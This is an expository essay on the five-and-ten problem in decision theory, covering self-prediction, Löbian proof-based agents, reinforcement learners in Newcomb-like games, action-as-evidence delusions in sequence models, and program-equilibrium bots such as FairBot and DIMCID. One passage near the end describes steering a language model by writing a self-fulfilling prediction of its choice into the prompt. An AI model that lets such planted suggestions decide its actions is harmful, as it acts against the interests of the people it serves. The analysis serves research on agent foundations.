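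Liu and Price answer with the example of a detective, Miss Marple, who until lunch was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and there is no other number to report. Any reasoner that takes time to update has periods like this, and they think deliberation is a way of updating one's view of what one will do.

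One could say that Marple still has the 75% stored, marked as out of date. Liu and Price accept this. If a stored number counts as a credence, the strong thesis is trivially false. In their 2018 preprint, *Deliberation and Prediction*, they also called the disagreements "model-relative". That description fits programs well, since a designer can choose whether to keep the old number in memory.

They still think the thesis has a sound core, based on what philosophers call transparency. To find out whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, someone who is still deciding answers "what will I do?" by considering what to do. This would explain why an agent can know more about itself than an onlooker does and yet have no prediction of its own choice.

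### A fact about minds, a norm or a design rule?

The strong thesis is doubtful as a claim about what people can do. If somebody interrupts your deliberation to ask what you will probably choose, you can usually give some answer. Rabinowicz suggests a milder version, in which the part of the mind that weighs evidence has the prediction but the part that chooses cannot access it. Psychologists would have to test that claim, since Rabinowicz, Levi and Hájek all argue without experiments. Researchers can measure self-prediction directly in artificial systems, as the next section describes.

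The thesis is more convincing as a norm. Vavova states it as the view that it isn't rational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence about what you are likely to do. This is too strict for later conduct, since someone who knows that she tends to back out of things may need to plan for it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds that the usual arguments don't support a blanket ban, but it argues that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some weight even for people who fall short of them. For the two bills, a modest norm would be that the agent mustn't count "I'm going to take the five anyway" as a reason against taking the ten. Most people would agree with that, including Hájek, I suspect, since it doesn't forbid the agent to have the belief.

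A program can't follow this norm by restraint, because it doesn't choose what its proof system proves. The designer has to intervene, and one option is to keep the agent from proving what it will do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in how it decides. A simple case is a program that reads a prediction of its output and does the opposite. The chicken rule similarly makes an agent take an action if it finds a proof, in one particular formal system, that it won't.

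The other option is to let the agent know its choice but keep that knowledge out of its valuations. Hájek reports Price's recent suggestion that a deliberating agent may have probabilities for its options as long as they are "muted", like an engine with the clutch disengaged. Agent D from the last section already works this way, so an agent can know its choice and still choose well, provided somebody has told it where its action affects the world.

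In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson (2017) distinguishes between uncertainty due to missing knowledge and uncertainty due to a decision one has the power to make but hasn't yet made. For a program still calculating which bill to take, the two seem to be the same, since it decides by finishing the calculation. They differ when the agent can't tell whether an act is under its present control.

Rabinowicz mentions a case like this, the absentminded driver, who can't tell whether he has already faced the same choice or will face it again. He may need to estimate what he does on the other occasions to work out what his options lead to. He decides the same way each time, so the estimate also applies to his current choice. An agent with exact copies elsewhere is in a similar position, and a rule against estimating its own choice would also bar it from estimating theirs.

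## Do the self-models of practical agents make the problem moot?

People predict their own choices from habit and mood, not from a description of their brains, and many programs never predict their choices at all. Both still take the ten-dollar bill. Since existing agents manage without a theory of untaken actions, perhaps nobody needs one.

There is a strong case that they do. Agent A takes the five because its proof system can use A's complete source code, and A searches for proofs about its own output and acts on any that favours the five. An ordinary route planner does none of this. It estimates a time for each route from distance and traffic and picks the shortest. A delivery robot that climbs stairs slowly does need a self-model to estimate those times, but the model only has to cover how the robot climbs and doesn't include which route it will choose.

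People have a further defence. Someone who imagines taking the five doesn't usually go on to think, "But I always take the larger bill, so this can't happen." If she did, taking the ten would be the only consistent possibility left, so she would take it.

Rough self-models may even be the only kind available. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold a fully detailed model of that world, itself included. This limit protects less against the five-and-ten problem than it seems to, because A's source code is only a few lines long and A can refer to all of it by quining. Running the code could take an enormous number of steps, but the Löbian proof shows what A returns without going through them.

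### What the puzzle is for

Demski and Garrabrant agree that intelligent machines probably won't fail like this. They use the puzzle because it shows that nobody can yet say how an agent should work out the consequences of its actions, even in a very simple case. They say their reason for discussing agents that know their own actions is not a worry that future machines will have trouble inferring those actions. People evidently do something that works, but attempts to write it down keep producing agents like A.

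Demski and Garrabrant compare their position to that of a theorist arguing with a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would run the theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. But Demski and Garrabrant concede that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. Someone who thinks the five-and-ten problem is moot can say that proof search makes the problem's model of an agent both impractical and too unlike practical agents.

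A designer would still have to specify which facts about itself an agent should ignore, so it doesn't help much to answer that people just ignore the awkward ones. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that ignores everything it knows about its own program can no longer account for the connection between its choice and its twin's.

Whether proof search makes A a bad model of practical agents depends on whether and how those agents fail. A practical agent may fail exactly as A does, by acting on a proof whose conclusion its own choice makes true. It may instead undervalue an action it doesn't take for some other reason, with no proof involved. If it does neither, the puzzle has little bearing on that agent.

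### Learning from rewards

A value-based reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received.

Suppose the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward it receives each time, and starts with estimates of 3 for the five and 2 for the ten. It takes the five and raises that estimate to 3.2, then to 3.38, and eventually almost to 5. The estimate for the ten stays at 2 because the learner never takes the ten, so each round widens the gap in favor of the five.

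The missing feedback fits the general pattern that Demski and Garrabrant describe, but they distinguish it from the proof-based case, where the agent's choice also helps make the low valuation "true". The learner undervalues an action it doesn't take, but its estimate of 2 is wrong and a single trial would count against it, so this isn't the Löbian failure.

The learner's mistake is also easier to repair. If it picks at random in 10% of rounds, it tries the ten about once in 20 rounds. Five trials raise the estimate for the ten to about 5.28, which is more than the estimate for the five can reach, so the learner switches after roughly 100 rounds. A learner that starts with estimates of 20 for both bills doesn't need random trials. Each time it takes a bill, the estimate for that bill falls, and once it has taken the five eleven times, the estimate for the five stays below 10.

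#### When the reward depends on the learner's habits

Learners have more trouble when something in the world predicts them. In an early test, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) put simple, unmodified learners into versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. One of them used SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes, including random ones. The learners learned to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The paper concluded that the choice depends most on what the experimenter rewards and how.

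In Newcomb's problem, if the prediction matches the learner's actual choice in 99% of rounds, taking one box pays far more on average, and the learner ends up taking one. If instead the predictor knows only the learner's habit, and fills the second box with probability p, where p is how often the learner takes one box, the learner's experience favours the wrong habit, as in the earlier example with the $100 bonus. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more on average, so the learner takes both more often, p falls, and the second box ends up empty.

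*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor knows only the agent's policy, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one isn't.

The theorem favors taking the ten, which is the only ratifiable policy because the ten is worth more whatever the learner's habits are. But the theorem can't apply to a learner that never tries the ten, since that learner has settled on the five. It must cover only learners that gather enough experience of each action to correct their estimates, and guarantees for exploring agents have the limits described earlier.

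Bell and colleagues also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases a learner normally can't converge to it and so never settles on any policy. In Death in Damascus, for example, only a 50-50 policy is ratifiable if Death knows the learner's habit. A learner that always takes the option with the higher estimate, except when exploring, never has a 50-50 policy, so it keeps switching between staying and leaving.

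Later work changed the learner. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian program does well in Newcomb's problem, and they think causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the problem's causal structure.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, the best-known kind, is a program trained to predict the next item in a sequence. A simple way to turn one into an agent is to train it on records of an expert's behaviour, have it predict the expert's next action, and carry out that action.

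*Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains why this can fail. The model may mistake its own actions for evidence about its task, an error the paper calls a delusion. This error occurs when something hidden from the model influenced the actions in the training records.

Suppose one of two envelopes holds $10 and the other $5. In each training record, a teacher who has a good idea which envelope holds the $10 points at an envelope several times before opening one. Each time the teacher points, there is a 90% chance that it is at the $10 envelope. A model trained on these records learns the pattern perfectly. It then has to choose an envelope itself, with no teacher and no information about the envelopes.

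1. The model predicts left or right with equal probability, and happens to point left.
2. In the records, a teacher who pointed left was right 90% of the time. The model reads its own action in the same way and gives a probability of 90% to the ten being on the left.
3. It now values the left envelope at 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50 and the right one at $5.50. The correct value for both is $7.50.
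4. It predicts that the next pointing will also be to the left, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.
5. After pointing left three times, it is 99.9% sure that the ten is on the left, although it has observed nothing except itself.

So the model undervalues an envelope because it isn't choosing it. This is much closer to the five-and-ten problem than the reinforcement learner's bad starting estimate is. Löb's theorem still plays no part, because the model's belief about the envelopes is already true or false, and its choice doesn't change what they contain.

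*Shaking the foundations* proposes treating an action as an intervention once the model has produced it. Pointing left then leaves the probability at 50%, and only opening an envelope changes it. But intervening requires access to a causal model of the situation, so the paper also explores training methods that teach the model to distinguish actions from observations. The model gets a counterfactual signal for actions, roughly what the teacher would have done at that point, and a factual signal for observations.

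According to the paper, a model can condition on its own actions without harm if no hidden factor links the actions and the observations, and many practical domains may be largely safe for this reason. The plain choice between two visible bills is one of them, because a teacher who can see both bills knows nothing about them that the model doesn't.

This research is from 2021, and developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on language models' own outputs. Training a model on the consequences of its own actions should weaken delusions of this kind, but it may not remove them in situations unlike those the model trained on.

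### Planning with a prediction of oneself

Some agents use a self-model to avoid planning every later step in detail. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. It values each action by supposing that it takes that action now and behaves as predicted afterwards, then takes the action with the highest value. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

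An agent of this design can be 95% sure that it will take the five and still value the ten at $10. It doesn't use the prediction for its current choice, because it supplies the action to its model of the environment as an input. Like agent D, it makes neither mistake with the two bills.

The prediction can still mislead the agent one step earlier. Suppose the bills are in a room, and the agent can either enter or accept $6 to stay outside. If it predicts a 95% chance that it would take the five, it values entering at 0.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $10 = $5.25, so it stays outside. If it had entered, it would have compared the bills and taken the ten. It undervalues entering because it overestimates its chance of taking the five, and staying outside keeps it from discovering the error.

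*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) goes further by including the agent's own actions in the world it predicts. The agent can then treat its action as evidence about other agents that may run similar algorithms. This allows kinds of cooperation that agents can't achieve if they leave themselves out of their world models.

The envelope-pointing model also treats its actions as evidence, but in its case this is a delusion. The difference is whether the correlation still holds when the agent itself chooses the action. The teacher pointed using knowledge the model lacks, so the model's own pointing is no evidence about the envelopes. An exact twin's choice would still match the agent's, so the agent's choice is evidence about the twin's. An agent that can't tell these cases apart will get one of them wrong, whether or not it treats its actions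 as evidence.

### Can language models predict their own choices?

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, for example whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They compared each model's predictions with those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were generally more accurate, which suggests that it had some information about itself that was not in those records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

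In a related experiment reported in January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices without any text that called the choices risky. When asked, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, also in 2025, were more sceptical. They asked models about grammar and word prediction and found no evidence that a model's answers reflected its own internal probabilities better than they reflected a very similar model's probabilities.

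These experiments support the idea that language models have partial and uneven self-models, as people do. They don't show whether a model's prediction of its choice distorts its view of the alternative. A direct test, which none of the three experiments included, would keep the bills the same, vary what the model predicts it will do, and measure what it thinks each bill is worth.

Language models also face a danger that Demski and Garrabrant describe for any agent that someone else can predict. A predictor may tell the agent what the agent is going to do. If the agent tends to act as predicted, the predictor can steer it by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce. If the agent always does the opposite, no accurate predictor can announce a prediction. The agent can protect itself by deciding in advance how it will respond to announced predictions. Whoever writes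 a language model's prompt can easily include a sentence such as "you are going to take the five". A model that went along with this would take the worse bill because it accepted a suggestion, not because it proved anything.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Programs that read source code come closest to agent A, and the Löbian argument affects what they do. FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each needs a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

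Let F be "the first FairBot cooperates" and G be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If F is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. So □F → G, and in the same way □G → F.
2. If "F and G" is provable, then F and G are each provable, so by line 1 both are true.
3. PA can read all this from the two programs, so it proves □(F and G) → (F and G).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "F and G". Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

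Slepnev was the first to prove this. An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an opponent whose source code is identical to its own. FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use proof systems that contradict each other. For example, one may assume that PA is consistent and the other that it isn't, because the argument relies only on what the two systems have in common.

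FairBot and agent A both make a statement true by finding a proof of it. FairBot benefits because it is programmed to cooperate when it finds the proof, while A loses because it is programmed to take the five.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show both sides of this with two programs that search through proofs of at most k characters. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default. For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD looks friendlier. If there were a short enough proof that CUPOD defects against itself, CUPOD would find it and defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

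Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do against each other, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% wrongly expected the search to run out and the programs to defect. They usually reasoned that a proof about a proof about a proof would never end.

Two CUPODs do worse than two programs that always cooperate, and they do so in the same way as A. The better action is the default, and they take the worse one if they find a proof. But the proof concerns only what CUPOD does, and contains no false-looking claim about what CUPOD would have got by cooperating.

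### The program that always defects

Another of their programs does rely on such a claim. DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") is supposed to avoid being exploited. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

Critch and colleagues asked readers what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates. They marked the exercise as easy and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. That seems right, since this opponent never defects, so DIMCID should find nothing.

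Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that the answer is wrong. For large enough k, DIMCID defects against every opponent:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. A few more lines then prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part is false.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if DIMCID's defection has a short proof, DIMCID defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it defects.

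The argument never uses the opponent's code. Line 2 makes the same inference as step 5 of the argument about A, where "if A returns 10, U returns 0" was true because A didn't return 10. DIMCID wrongly concludes that even an unconditional cooperator would punish it for cooperating.

The mistake doesn't always lower DIMCID's payoff. In the game that Duclaux and colleagues use, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection is worth 0, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 3. DIMCID therefore gets 3 against the unconditional cooperator. It gets 0 against DUPOC, which defects too because it can't prove that DIMCID cooperates. A program that always cooperates gets 2 against DUPOC. DIMCID's case against DUPOC therefore closely resembles the five-and-ten problem, in a setting that other researchers created for different reasons. It also weakens the suggestion that only someone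 looking for a paradox would write such a program. DIMCID's designers meant it as a sensible precaution and published the wrong answer about it, although the same paper correctly proved that DIMCID defects against itself.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

The Lean formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. People designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's language models wrote most of the code. This bears on whether language models are too unlike agent A to share its problem, because models that can write Lean proofs of Löbian theorems can do the reasoning that A uses. They differ from A in not having its rule for acting on that reasoning.

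The checked results include the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the cooperation of two DUPOCs, and the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had only conjectured. DUPOC and CUPOD are the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. That alone doesn't prove they take opposite actions, because exchanging the words in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which the exchange turns every proof into another proof of the same length. In that system, the two programs must act oppositely for every k, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

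A separate 2026 library by A. M. Berns formalises FairBot and related agents with no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work.

Some outcomes remain open even with these tools, because a program may have to prove that another program's search fails, and that proof can take more work than the search did. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against itself, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. In a sound system it therefore finds no proof and defects, so "it defects" is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

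Because of the same gap, the Löbian argument about agent A doesn't also work for the ten. A proof that no contradiction can be derived in n characters or fewer must itself be at least n^ε characters long, for some positive ε. Whether about n characters would be enough is an open question.

### Could anyone run these programs?

DUPOC checks every string in alphabetical order, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A practical program would order its search better. Critch and colleagues observe that if the first string on the list were the proof of cooperation, both DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a sensible search could finish on an ordinary computer, and list this as an open problem.

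Programs can also use each other's code without proving anything about it. Levine describes strategies that run the opponent's code and respond to the result. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each sometimes acts without simulating. These programs don't use Löb's theorem, and supporters think they are more robust than programs that do.

Real agents would rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and varied how much each program knew about its opponent. At one setting for how cautious the programs were, every equilibrium was mutual defection when this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With full information, every fully cooperative equilibrium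 among the eight programs they studied gave DUPOC a probability of at least one in nine. So there may be some pressure to build programs that reason as FairBot does, although eight programs are weak evidence about real software.

Critch and colleagues think the argument may apply to human institutions too. Two companies that each cooperate once sure the other will too could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement that they are going to cooperate. The statement would be circular, but their policies would make it true. Companies that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection would be in CUPOD's position, and becoming more transparent could lead them to defect. These claims about institutions are conjectures, but the case for programs is more definite. If two DUPOCs can finish their proofs on an ordinary computer, two CUPODs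 with the same kind of search should be able to finish theirs too, and would prove that they both defect.
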